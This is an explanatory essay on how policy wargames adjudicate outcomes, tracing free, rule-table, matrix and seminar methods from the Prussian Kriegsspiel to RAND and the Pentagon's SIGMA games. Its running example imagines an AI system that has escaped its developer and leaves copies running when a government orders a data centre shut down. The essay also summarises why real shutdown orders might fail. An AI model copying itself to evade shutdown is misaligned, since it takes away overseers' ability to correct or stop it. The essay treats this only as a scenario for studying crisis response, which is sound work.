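# Free, matrix and rules-based adjudication in policy wargames

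## How a wargame decides what happens next

A policy wargame is an exercise in which people play governments, companies or other organisations in an invented crisis, decide what those organisations do, and then deal with the consequences. The crisis often does not involve war. The modern technique comes from the Prussian army of the 1820s, and businesses, emergency services, aid agencies and universities now use it too. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term for everything from a small seminar exercise to a multi-day event with several teams.

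The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that wargamers share no single definition of a wargame and offers a working one: a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has a broader definition, which covers any conflict or competition in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Under both definitions, officials who only talk through a scenario have not played a wargame, because their choices did not change what they faced next.

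In a wargame, somebody has to invent or work out what happens in the game world as a result of the players' moves, which wargamers call adjudication. Whoever does it is the umpire, though many organisers say facilitator, game master, control or white cell. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, summarises an argument by the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin that the umpire is the dominant player in any game, because whoever settles the moves controls the reality that everyone else sees. If the umpire thinks sanctions never work, they will not work in that game, and a careless reader of the final report may mistake this for a finding about sanctions.

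### One turn, and an order to a data centre

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes play as a loop. The players study the situation the game presents, decide what situation they want to reach, choose a course of action they think will achieve it, and act. The umpire or game system then compares their actions, and the resources behind them, with what the opponents are doing, allowing for time, place and circumstance. This produces a new situation, and the loop starts again.

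Suppose the game is about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The umpire tells the team playing a national government that such a system has escaped its developer and is probably running in a particular cloud provider's data centre. The team orders the provider to shut the site down. Another team plays the provider, and it may comply, stall or call its lawyers. The umpire then has to decide whether the site was shut down, how long that took, and whether the system was still there when it happened.

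Lawmakers have proposed powers of this kind. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or disable an AI system, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). British MPs have backed an amendment that would let a minister turn off data centres in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government had not endorsed the amendment at the time of that report.

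*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why such an order might fail to shut down an AI system in the United States. The data centre's operator may be unwilling, out of reach or itself compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but courts take time. Copies of the system may already be running on machines that its developer does not control. If the authorities cut the electricity instead, backup generators may keep the site running.

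A free umpire would weigh considerations like these, perhaps after consulting a lawyer and an engineer, and announce that the provider complied nine hours late and that a copy had left in the meantime. An umpire using a rule table would find the row for a shutdown order to a cooperative provider, read the chance of success the designer set before the game (say 60 per cent), and roll a die.

The government team cannot tell from either answer whether its plan is working. Turnitsa notes that adjudication usually produces tangible effects and leaves the players to interpret them. Both sides may think they are winning. Adjudication also has to cover what each side would know of the effects, which Caffrey includes in his definition of the term in *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms*. In the data-centre case, that could matter more than the shutdown, because a government that knows the site is shut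 down but doesn't know about the copy will spend its next turn on the wrong problem.

### From the umpire's judgment to the rule book

Wargames are usually classified by how much the rules settle and how much they leave to the umpire. In free adjudication, the umpire decides by judgment, without binding rules. In rules-based adjudication, also called rigid, written rules, tables or a computer model fix the outcome or its odds before play. The terms "free" and "rigid" go back to the Prussian Kriegsspiel. Semi-rigid adjudication lies between the two, with rules that produce a result the umpire may change or overrule. For example, if a dice roll determines that the shutdown of an AI system succeeded, but a player moved the system to another country an hour earlier, a semi-rigid umpire can reject the result.

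Turnitsa describes the trade-offs of each approach. Rigid systems are fast and can run without an umpire, if someone can enter the inputs in time. Free adjudication can handle situations that no rule covers, and it lets umpires explain why an action succeeded or failed, whereas a table would give only the losses. But it takes a lot of the umpires' time and lets in their opinions and biases. Semi-rigid adjudication has some of the strengths of both, but it is also slow because the umpires have to apply the rules as well as deliberate.

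Policy games depend on subjective judgment at both ends of this scale. OPAnalytics, in *Adjudication*, a background page for a course given to the Australian Defence Force, points out that with strength ratings for military units the umpire has less to judge, but only because the game's designer has to judge it instead. For gunnery, the designer can at least consult trials and historical records. Tom Mouat, the British officer whose slides appear as Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, classes politics, influence and cyber operations as "unmeasurable", because human nature or a lack of data dominates. The 60 per cent in the data-centre table belongs in that class. Somebody guessed it, but the guess was written down before play, where a critic can find it.

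The seminar game, a facilitated discussion of a scenario, sits towards the free end. The organisers judge outcomes loosely, script them in advance or do not adjudicate them at all. In the version that Turnitsa describes, players propose actions, experts accept or challenge them, and the umpires report how the situation has changed. The group can also go back in the timeline to try something else. The UK Ministry of Defence says that a seminar game may use semi-rigid adjudication but "tends towards free".

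"Tabletop exercise" (TTX) is a less helpful label because it covers any discussion-based exercise in assigned roles, however its outcomes are decided. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes some tabletop exercises in which a single facilitator handles everything, and others that need more structure and mostly use a matrix game to provide it.

In a matrix game, the players argue for and against each action, and the arguments set its chance of success. Its place on the scale from free to rules-based adjudication is less clear. Turnitsa treats it as a variant of what he calls open adjudication, in which the participants talk the outcome through together. NATO's handbook classifies it as consensus adjudication. *Types of Wargame*, by Wargame Developments, orders games by the extent of their written rules and lists matrix games before even the free Kriegsspiel.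 Matrix games are hard to place because their rules prescribe how people argue but barely limit what they may do or determine what would follow.

### Rules, dice and who decides

A single scale from free to rigid is too simple to describe all these differences. Turnitsa's taxonomy classifies adjudication by formality, chance and resolution. Formality can be rigid, semi-rigid, free or open. In terms of chance, a method is either deterministic or stochastic, meaning that it includes a random element. Resolution is the level of detail: an entity-level game would track each official and each server hall, while an aggregated one would determine only whether the shutdown worked. Turnitsa thinks aggregation often suits games of discovery, because the missing detail may not matter to the choice under study.

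Rules-based adjudication doesn't have to involve dice, though people tend to associate the two. In a deterministic method, the same inputs always give the same output. If a naval gun fires 100 rounds and each has a 0.25 chance of hitting, the umpire records 25 hits. This averaging doesn't work for an order to shut down a data centre, because nobody can carry out six-tenths of a clean shutdown. A deterministic rule then has to treat the most likely result as certain.

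A stochastic method allows unlikely results to occur. OPAnalytics gives the example of a shot at a vehicle, with four possible results: a 12 per cent chance of destroying it, 9 per cent of immobilising it, 14 per cent of disabling its weapons and 65 per cent of no serious damage. The computer draws a random number, 0.18321, which falls between 0.12 and 0.21, so the vehicle is immobilised. A designer could build the shutdown table in the same way, with invented odds of 60 per cent for a clean stop, 25 per cent for a dark site and a surviving copy, and 15 per cent for a provider that goes to court. A draw of 0.71 would then mean that a copy survives.

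Practitioners disagree about how much chance a game needs. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that wargames must include chance because it is always present in war. Mouat's slides give good reasons for using it, including that nobody can account for every factor, but add that it can be a distraction when the game is mainly about the leaders' decisions, and that many games do without it.

The distinction between deterministic and stochastic adjudication seems to apply to free methods too. Turnitsa limits it to rigid and semi-rigid methods because, he argues, free adjudication has no system for chance to act on. But in his own account of the matrix game, a referee hears the arguments, sets a probability and rolls a die. A free umpire can also set a probability, such as one in three, and roll a die without hearing any arguments.

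Wargames also differ in who decides the outcome. Mouat's list includes one person's judgment, the senior officer present, a panel, a results table, consensus and a vote. Epstein reports that the US Naval War College treats this as a separate dimension of adjudication. In closed adjudication the umpires decide without the players, while in open adjudication the players are in the room. Turnitsa puts "open" on his scale of formality, but the term describes who is present. Organisers sometimes appoint a separate white cell to head off players' doubts about the facilitator. Computer adjudication can be either rules-based or free. A combat simulation applies fixed rules, but a language model that reads a move and decides its result is adjudicating freely.

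The table takes the order to the data centre through the usual arrangements. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Fixed before play | Chance | Who decides | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free umpire | Nothing binding | Optional | Umpire or panel | The provider complies nine hours late and a copy escapes |
| Semi-rigid | A table that the umpire may overrule | Usually | Umpire, starting from the table | The dice give a clean stop; the umpire overrules them because the system had already moved |
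| Rule table with dice | The odds | Yes | Designer, in advance | A draw of 0.71 leaves a copy running |
| Rule table without dice | The outcome | No | Designer, in advance | A cooperative provider always stops the system |
| Matrix game | The procedure for arguing | Usually | Players and umpire | After arguments on both sides the umpire sets the odds at 50 per cent and rolls |
| Seminar game | Little, or a script | Usually none | Facilitator, often with the group | The group discusses the order and the facilitator moves the story on |

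### The same answer and the right answer

Both handbooks state flatly that wargames are not reproducible. This is hard to dispute for a complete run, meaning one playing of a game from start to finish, because players' choices vary from person to person and from day to day. But the dice and the umpire also cause variation, and an organiser can reduce the variation from those two. The kind of reproducibility that matters for adjudication is how far a second run, or a second umpire given the same moves, would produce the same outcomes.

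The second-umpire test is useful because it takes the players out of the comparison. Epstein tried a version of it with AI models as umpires, which ruled twice on the same 378 moves with the die rolls held constant. Between the two passes, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. As Epstein notes, the direction is unsurprising, because an umpire who starts from a number in a rule book has less discretion. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its players followed a script, so the percentages should not be applied to human umpires.

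Epstein also warns that "stable is not the same as right". A valid outcome, in the strict sense, is one that resembles what would really happen, but wargamers often use the word more loosely. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), written for a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, uses a working definition with four conditions: the sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design, the play follows the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The paper rightly calls these conditions necessary but insufficient, since a game could meet all four and still use odds that are badly wrong.

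A game can be reproducible without being valid. If the rule is that a cooperative provider always stops the system, every umpire will apply it identically and every run will produce the same result on this point. But if in reality copies tend to be elsewhere by the time an order arrives, every run will be wrong in the same way, and the consistency will make the error more persuasive. The working group had this sort of danger in mind when it proposed that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker".

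For the reverse case, suppose that the true chance of a clean stop were 60 per cent and that the designer had somehow got it right. Two runs with dice would then agree on whether the order worked only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A rule that always gave success would produce the same result every time, but it would be wrong in two cases out of five. The dice reproduce the spread of results over many runs, which a single run cannot show. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore advises playing several games before drawing firm conclusions, and cautions that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible without showing that it is probable.

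An organiser can check reproducibility by giving the same moves to another umpire, but checking validity requires a real event for comparison. Designers can check a table of gunnery results against firing trials, but the designer who assigned 60 per cent to the shutdown order has no comparable record to consult.

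## The Prussian Kriegsspiel, from tables to the umpire's judgment

In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a young lieutenant in the Prussian artillery, published the rules for the first wargame that an army adopted for serious training. They included tables for gunfire, which he said he had based on firing trials. "Kriegsspiel" is German for wargame, but in English it usually means his game and the ones that Prussian officers developed from it. His father, a Prussian official, had built an earlier version for the king in 1812, a large wooden cabinet with porcelain terrain tiles that cost far too much to mass-produce. The son's version came in a box, and after a demonstration at Berlin Castle, the chief of the general staff called it "schooling for war" and the king ordered a set for every regiment.

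### The game of 1824

Reisswitz used a topographical map at a scale of 1:8,000, on which a kilometre of ground takes up 12.5 centimetres. Small blocks stood for bodies of troops, and each block covered the area its troops would occupy at that scale.

The umpire began by telling each side the general situation, its forces and its objective. The players then wrote orders as they would to real subordinates and gave them to the umpire. Only he moved the blocks, based on how he thought the troops would understand the orders, so a vague order might send a battalion to the wrong village. He could also delay a message for a turn or two, lose it or give it to the enemy, since all of this could happen to a message carried on horseback. He put blocks on the map only for troops that both sides could see, and kept track of the others himself.

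A turn represented two minutes. A table of movement rates allowed a cavalry squadron 400 paces over open ground, 250 through light forest and 100 uphill. When troops fought, the umpire rolled one of five special dice, whose faces showed different scores for different situations. One die, for example, was for infantry fire in the open and hand-to-hand fighting at even odds, and another was for hand-to-hand fighting at three to one. According to Vego's *German War Gaming* (2012), the game needed at least two umpires, one to move the troops and one to settle attacks and record losses.

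Suppose two half-battalions of line infantry, Red and Blue, fire at each other in the open. Under Reisswitz's 1824 rules, each has 450 men and can absorb 90 points of damage, so each point represents five men. The umpire rolls the die and reads off the score. (The scores here are invented, but the strengths and thresholds are from the rules.) In the first turn Red takes 10 points, which the umpire records by moving Red's pin ten dots down the infantry column of a printed loss sheet, and Blue takes 6. In the second turn Red takes 8 more and Blue 7. Red has now lost 18 points, or 90 men, and Blue 13, or 65 men.

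The first threshold is 15 points, a sixth of the unit's strength. Red has passed it, so the umpire replaces Red's block with a shorter one marked 5/6. This leaves a gap in the line that enemy troops can slip through unless Red has a reserve to fill it. Blue is two points short of the threshold and keeps its full-length block. At 30 points the umpire would give Red a block marked 4/6, and at 45 points, or 225 men, he would take Red off the map, because a half-battalion that had lost half its men usually ran away. A cavalry squadron of 90 riders had 60 points, so the 10-point loss that removed 50 of Red's men would have removed only 15 riders.

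Two umpires who saw the same dice throws would record the same losses, but they might still disagree about whether Red and Blue had seen each other, or whether Red's commander had ordered his men to stand and fire.

Designers of the period disagreed about whether wargames should use dice, and *Models of war 1770–1830* (Schuurman, 2017) describes the objections. Georg Venturini, who published a game in 1798, wanted the result to depend only on the players' will and excluded even the luck of the weather. Another designer, Aretin, accepted in 1830 that chance matters in real war but disliked that one throw of a die could ruin the cleverest manoeuvre. Reisswitz took a middle course and used dice mainly to decide the results of combat.

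### Where the numbers came from

Reisswitz served in Berlin on the commission that tested new artillery and tactics. According to Wintjes, in *Kriegsspieler of the Month*, this gave him access to data from test firings that had begun in the early 1810s, some of which the military reformer Scharnhorst had published in 1813. So the tables could have been based on real measurements, and Reisswitz said they were.

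Wintjes accepts that Reisswitz had access to the trial results but doubts the accuracy of his figures. Another officer, Carl von Decker, later revised the rules because some of the weapons effects were too unrealistic. Nobody knows whether the trials themselves were faulty or Reisswitz miscalculated or made up some of the numbers.

Even perfect firing trials would have supported only part of the system, because they can show how often a musket hits a target but not when soldiers under fire will run away. The rule that a half-battalion leaves the map after losing half its men presumably came from somebody's experience of battle, as did the odds for hand-to-hand fighting.

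### How rigid the original was

Military historians class the 1824 game as rigid, a label that suits its loss tables better than the rest of the game. Schuurman finds the rules remarkably short for such a sophisticated game and attributes this to the umpire, whom he calls a "rule sink" because the umpire handled whatever the rules left out. Reisswitz considered adding rules to prevent bad play but decided they would distract from the main issues. He expected players to know their profession, and if a player still tried something absurd, the umpire could forbid it.

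Vego, by contrast, writes that the rules covered virtually every contingency for units up to divisions and corps. Schuurman is more convincing because he cites Reisswitz's own reason for leaving rules out, although he notes that he could not consult some of the separate tables and may underestimate how much they covered. The two accounts are compatible if the tables dealt with losses in detail and the umpire decided most other things, which would now count as semi-rigid adjudication.

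The rules grew after Reisswitz's death in 1827. *Supplement zu den bisherigen Kriegsspiel-Regeln* (1828), a supplement to the existing rules, ran to 38 pages with an engraved plate of the dice. A Berlin club's manual of 1846 made the game more realistic and more complicated. In 1862 Wilhelm von Tschischwitz, an infantry officer, added railways, the telegraph and breech-loading rifles, which could hit troops at 900 paces, compared with 400 for muskets. He also replaced the special dice with ordinary ones and added tables for interpreting the throws. Vego names Tschischwitz, Thilo von Trotha and an engineer called Neumann as the leading proponents of the rigid game. This is a little unfair to Tschischwitz, whose method of calculating losses was simpler than Reisswitz's. Trotha's rules of 1869 were more complicated than Tschischwitz's.

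Players could also exploit detailed rules. Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, a short online history, says that many players began to use and abuse the rules to win instead of studying military problems. In the exchange of fire above, a Blue commander who had learned the thresholds and kept count could pull his men back at 13 points, just before a gap opened in his line, timing the retreat in a way no real officer could.

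### Meckel's three platoons

For several decades the game had few players. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, describes a regimental commander who valued the king's gift almost as highly as the regimental flag and kept it in storage. The regiment gave up the game after one session ended in a drunken brawl. Interest returned with Prussia's wars against Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871. A bibliography that Schuurman uses lists no German publications on wargames for the 1850s, 11 for the 1860s and 31 for the 1870s.

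Many of the new publications criticized the game. Klemens Meckel, a first lieutenant and veteran of the war with France, set out the complaints most systematically in 1873. He thought that the rules made the umpire's job unattractive by keeping him from passing on his own military views to the players. He also thought that they ignored the particular character of each fight. Calculating losses in detail slowed the game without making the results much more realistic. Meckel also complained that many umpires were uninterested or incapable, and that they made a game already prone to mechanical play even more mechanical.

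Meckel's best example is a small infantry attack. Three Red platoons advance across an open field against two Blue platoons in a good defensive position, and lose a third of their men on the way. Red then has the equivalent of two platoons against Blue's two, which under the traditional rules gave it a good chance of winning. Meckel objected that Red's morale would suffer long before it had lost a third of its men. He said young officers who learned from such results would live in "a world of illusions" until their first battle.

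Meckel blamed the error on using one calculation for the whole attack. In his version, the umpire stops after each round, considers the men's physical condition and morale, and picks a column in the results table before throwing the dice. As Red's losses mount, the umpire can lower Red's odds from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest".

Suppose, for illustration, that the three columns give Red chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and that one failed throw stops the attack. A single throw on the first column gives Red an even chance of taking the position. Three throws on successive columns give it 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. Part of the drop comes from the number of throws, because three even throws would reduce Red's chance to 1 in 8. So the umpire can influence the result by how many throws he requires as well as by which column he picks, and the number of throws is easier to overlook.

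Meckel's method is hard to classify. Schuurman classes it as rigid because it kept the dice and tables, while Vego presents Meckel as an advocate of free play who was not ready to break with the rigid style completely. "Semi-rigid" describes the method better than either label, since the umpire judged the odds and the dice settled the result. Meckel had also complained that the game was slow, but Schuurman sensibly doubts that more dice throws and table lookups made it faster.

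### Verdy removes the dice and tables

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had headed the general staff's intelligence section during the war with France, was more interested in why officers who tried the game so often gave it up. He reported that their usual explanation was "We have no one here who knows how to conduct the game properly." The quotation is from an English translation, as quoted in The Spectator's review of it, *Kriegsspiel* (1884).

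Verdy blamed the technical procedure. He thought beginners stopped playing because they could not handle the rules, the dice and the tables of losses. He was partly right. When the game became popular in the early 1870s, the army needed many more umpires. Plenty of officers had the military knowledge, but few were willing to study the rules.

In *Beitrag zum Kriegsspiel* ("Contribution to the War Game", 1876), Verdy got rid of the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. His model was the staff ride, in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops by written order. The umpire decided the outcome of each fight by his own judgment, without loss tables, and had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy realised that the same method would work indoors if a map replaced the ground.

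His book is a full account of one invented game, not a manual. The game is played on a map of the country around Leipzig. An eastern detachment of two infantry battalions, two cavalry squadrons and an artillery battery has to protect its division's left flank and explore the area around Zwenkau, a town the enemy has occupied. Both sides advance until the umpire decides they can see each other, after which they play in turns. The umpire measures marches with a ruler but estimates the result of each fight from the conditions at the time. Verdy comments on every step and often explains what a commander should have done instead.

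Accounts differ on whether dice disappeared completely. The International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, an overview by a club of modern enthusiasts, says that Verdy's umpire could either set odds and roll an ordinary die or do without one. Schuurman says that Verdy stopped using dice entirely. The subtitle of the 1877 French translation, Verdy du Vernois's *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre*, supports Schuurman by describing the book as an example of operations "without the help of tables or dice". The club may be describing later practice.

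Verdy did not claim to have invented much. His own wargaming club had made similar changes nearly twenty years earlier, and an anonymous author had published a free game for Swiss militia officers in 1840. Meckel observed that players had been "emancipating themselves from the rules" for decades. This makes it hard to say which kind of game deserves credit for Prussia's victories. One Prussian general, Prince Hohenlohe-Ingelfingen, believed that wargames were a major reason officers made decisions so quickly in the war of 1870–71. Those officers had trained before Verdy's book came out, with rule books they may not have followed.

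### The case against free play

Verdy wanted to help units that had nobody able to run the game. But an umpire without tables needs better judgment, and writers of the time pointed out that only very good umpires could run a free game. These writers suggested free play for the general staff and rigid play for the regiments, which would have left the tables with the regimental officers who had struggled with them.

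Verdy had made the umpire's job easier to learn, but the Spectator's reviewer, who admired his book, still thought that "a good umpire is probably as rare as a good commander". In his view, the value of a game depended almost entirely on the umpire, who could make it fascinating or "as dreary as an average sermon", and he blamed the shortage of good umpires for the game's limited popularity in England.

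According to the Naval Postgraduate School's history, an umpire might also feel obliged to give way when a player who outranked him disagreed with a ruling. Under the older rules, a captain could point to the table, but free adjudication left him with only his own opinion to set against that of a general who might later have a say in his promotion.

Bias is harder to detect. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff from 1891 to 1906, used wargames to rehearse his plans for invading France through Belgium. Vego reports that these games routinely ended with the French army encircled. He does not blame the umpiring, and a sound plan could have produced the same results. But an umpire would have needed courage to tell Schlieffen that his plan had failed, and because most German wargames were free by then, a sceptic would have had no written odds to check.

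Many organisers combined rigid and free play. In the game that The Spectator describes, movement rates were fixed, the umpires could use the loss tables or decide the losses themselves, and dice settled fights between forces of fairly equal strength. Keeping dice for even fights makes sense because most experienced officers will agree on the result when one side is much stronger, but any ruling by the umpire can look like favouritism when the sides are close. Impatience also led some officers to favour free play. Farrand Sayre, an American brigadier general, recommended it to his compatriots because the rigid game had exhausted even the Germans, and "we have less patience than the Germans".

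### Umpires who had fought the wars on the map

Free adjudication was easier to defend in Verdy's Germany than its critics' objections suggest, mainly because many umpires had fought in the campaigns of the 1860s and 1870s. They had seen infantry attacks and cavalry patrols like the ones they were judging, often when the players had seen fewer. The Naval Postgraduate School's history attributes the free game's success to this experience, which made the rulings plausible, and players rarely challenged them. Players who rarely challenged an umpire would also rarely catch his mistakes, but an umpire who had watched an attack across open ground fail had better evidence about morale than Reisswitz's table provided.

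The games were also mainly for training. If the umpire wrongly ruled that an attack had failed, the discussion afterwards could still teach the commander to scout the position first. The organisers only had to judge whether an officer had reasoned well, which took a believable situation and a good critic. Testing a war plan is more demanding because the conclusions depend on the game's outcome.

Schuurman connects the success of free play with mission tactics, the Prussian practice of telling a subordinate what to achieve and leaving him to decide how. This only works if officers think alike, and the general staff trained them to do so, partly through wargames. Such training probably made two umpires more likely to give the same ruling on the same moves, but it would also have made them likely to overlook the same things.

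According to the Naval Postgraduate School's history, as the veterans retired, their successors could not adjudicate with the same credibility. An officer who was 25 when war broke out in 1870 would have been 69 in 1914.

A free wargame could lose credibility and still be accurate. Before the First World War, the German and Russian general staffs each used one to test an encounter in East Prussia similar to the one they fought there in 1914, and according to Schuurman they drew similar conclusions. The German army prepared on the basis of its game and won the battle of Tannenberg, while the Russian army failed to act on what it had learned. This is about as close as the period comes to giving the same problem to a second umpire, and the rival staffs had no reason to defer to each other. But it is only one case, and people remember it because the battle took place. The problem was also familiar,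 since both staffs had spent years studying how armies march and fight.

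## RAND's political games and the rise of the seminar game

Verdy's umpires could draw on wars they had fought. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute funded mainly by the US Air Force, wanted to game a conflict between two nuclear powers, which nobody had experienced. RAND's mathematicians tried rules-based adjudication and its social scientists tried free adjudication. Both groups called their game the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives.

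### The mathematicians' game

In the mathematicians' game of 1954, a few players ran nineteen countries between them for two weeks. Each country had a simple economy with five commodities. Players could trade, form alliances, take control of other countries, organise strikes and sabotage, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons.

Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts to help set up the model but not to exercise any "intuitive judgment" once play began. He compared a player to an analogue computer that receives inputs from the game and returns decisions. His colleague Alexander Mood hoped that fixed rules would let RAND test war plans scientifically.

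The rules included a table of losses from hydrogen bombs, which survives in a 1955 version. A first strike destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. An attack counted as a first strike only if the attacking country had not been hit earlier that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise the losses were 30, 15 and 15 per cent. A third row, presumably for a heavier attack, gave 60, 40 and 30 per cent in all cases.

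Suppose two countries start with 100 units of capital each. Whoever strikes first leaves the enemy with 50. The weakened enemy's reply destroys only 30, so the aggressor keeps 70. The aggressor also keeps 85 per cent of its population, while the enemy keeps 70 per cent. Unless the heavier attack was available, a player who expected a war had a good reason to start it.

Players did start wars. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time. Emery thinks the game's abstraction made players casual about nuclear weapons, though he admits the reason is uncertain. The loss table is a simpler explanation, if the designers were already using something like it in 1954.

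The social scientists attacked the game as unrealistic. The only political scientist among the players complained that it left no room for real political action. Staff at the laboratory that hosted the game objected that the players could see each other's boards, so the referees could not control who knew what. Helmer replied that he had never aimed for realism in detail, and that the players had bribed, threatened and subverted each other throughout.

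This was a fair reply to the political scientist, but it did not help with the original aim of predicting the consequences of American strategies. The game gave no firm results about how governments would behave, and RAND's mathematicians moved on to computer-based games that could handle more variables. The loss figures from those games, like the odds in the data-centre table, were not based on any comparable event.

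### Referees and "Nature"

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues in RAND's social science division designed the rival game, in which regional specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Goldhamer and Speier (1959) called the technique "political gaming" in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*. The game's sixteen written rules covered procedure and left the referees to decide the consequences of a move.

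A team submitted each move in writing, with a date, and said who should know about it. The referee could ask why the team had chosen the move and what it expected to happen next. He then ruled on whether the team's government could really make the move, given its laws, past behaviour and weapons. The team could argue, but if it lost, it had to amend the move or pass. The referee also decided what the other teams found out, and he could leak part of a move or give them false information.

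A separate group called "Nature" supplied events that no government controlled, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of leaders. Goldhamer thought that without it the game would reduce the world to what governments chose to do.

In a hypothetical game, the Soviet team secretly offers West Germany talks on reunification. The referee accepts the move as feasible but lets the American team hear only a rumour. He then rules that the German public likes the idea. Nature adds the death of the French prime minister. The American team now has to respond to an offer it cannot confirm, while West Germany is tempted by it and France has no prime minister.

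The referee could also replay the game from an earlier date, with a different move or different consequences. Replaying the same move with different consequences would have shown the players how much of the game's history depended on the referee's ruling.

RAND played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two runs took a few days each and mainly tested the design. For the third, a dozen staff members worked about half-time for four weeks. The fourth occupied 13 people almost full-time for a month, including three senior diplomats from the State Department.

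Some of its results came from the interaction between teams. The Soviet team adopted a peaceful foreign policy while continuing to modernise its forces, which divided NATO more effectively than a threat might have. The European players became reluctant to pay for weapons until somebody could explain how a war in Europe would make sense. The French team kept changing its government and its commitments, which frustrated the Americans. These quarrels led to an analysis of the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies. The organisers considered this analysis one of the game's most useful products.

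Goldhamer and Speier claimed that political games could educate players, suggest problems for research, and test a strategy before it was tried in reality. The last claim is much bolder than the other two. In 1954, Goldhamer had written that he was not trying to develop an efficient way to test Cold War strategies. Four runs, two of them mostly trials, don't seem enough to explain this change in ambition.

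No player used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. Emery attributes this to the game's realism, which made the players feel responsible for what they did. Some evidence supports this explanation. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that people who called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make decisions in the game. In later games of the same type at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 64.9 per cent of participants reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement.

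But the two Cold War Games differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of realism. The social scientists recruited different players, kept moves secret and let referees reject moves. They also told most teams to do what they thought their government would do, and a player following that instruction might avoid nuclear war without feeling anything. The American team is better evidence for Emery's argument, because its players were free to try any strategy they thought best.

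### SIGMA I-64

The technique spread through lectures, visiting appointments and the diplomats who had played. Davison took it to MIT, where Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official, ran a game about the collapse of the Polish government. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) admitted that people still raised their eyebrows at "grown men playing such games".

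*On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones 1985) instead credits the economist Thomas Schelling with starting free-form gaming at RAND. William Jones, who had worked on RAND's games since the mid-1950s, writes that the existing war games neglected politics and the earlier political games neglected military forces. The two accounts are compatible if Schelling's contribution was the crisis game, which combined politics and military forces in one urgent confrontation.

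By the 1960s the Pentagon was running crisis games of its own. Between 1962 and 1967 it played ten on Southeast Asia, under the name SIGMA. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes one held from 6 to 9 April 1964, which was meant to test American strategies for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. The game had three teams of about 15 players, free adjudication and only two moves.

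The Blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion about the series, the teams received a scenario and replied in writing with their military and political actions. A control team of experts assessed the moves, updated the scenario and asked for another round. Everyone discussed the outcome at the end.

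The SIGMA games are famous because they seemed to predict the war. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, report that in the games, bombing repeatedly failed to defeat the Viet Cong and the United States was drawn into a long and costly war. The report on SIGMA I-64 warned that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public. In the series, US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing.

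The date is less impressive because the players included officials who were helping to make American policy. If they knew what the government was considering, they could get close to its timetable without any special insight into the war. North Vietnam's actions were harder to predict. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) describes a Pentagon game later in 1964 in which the North Vietnamese team, led by the American general Earle Wheeler, sent more troops south when the Americans bombed.

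Control also had to decide how much damage the bombs did and how the people being bombed reacted, which left the games open to criticism. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, were among the players who called the games biased or useless. One complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power. In the 1966 game, Blue and control were still arguing about whether bombing could get North Vietnam to negotiate, and, as in Schlieffen's games, they had no written odds to check.

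The games changed some minds. The director of the CIA, John McCone, and the under secretary of state, George Ball, both recorded that they had lost confidence in bombing. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. But Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran the study that included the later 1964 game, told the Los Angeles Times that he thought the president had probably read the results, but that policymakers felt they had no alternative.

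### How the crisis game became a seminar

By 1985 "seminar game" was one of several names for the crisis game. Jones explains that the name came from the way each team decided its moves, by discussing them around a table as a seminar would. It referred only to these discussions within teams. The game still had opposing teams and a control group that judged the results.

The games also became shorter. RAND's fourth run had taken a month, whereas SIGMA I-64 took four days. Jones explains that a useful game needs knowledgeable players, whose time is valuable. Organisers saved time by stopping the game clock while teams deliberated and by having the teams move simultaneously. Even so, he writes, the games could rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end.

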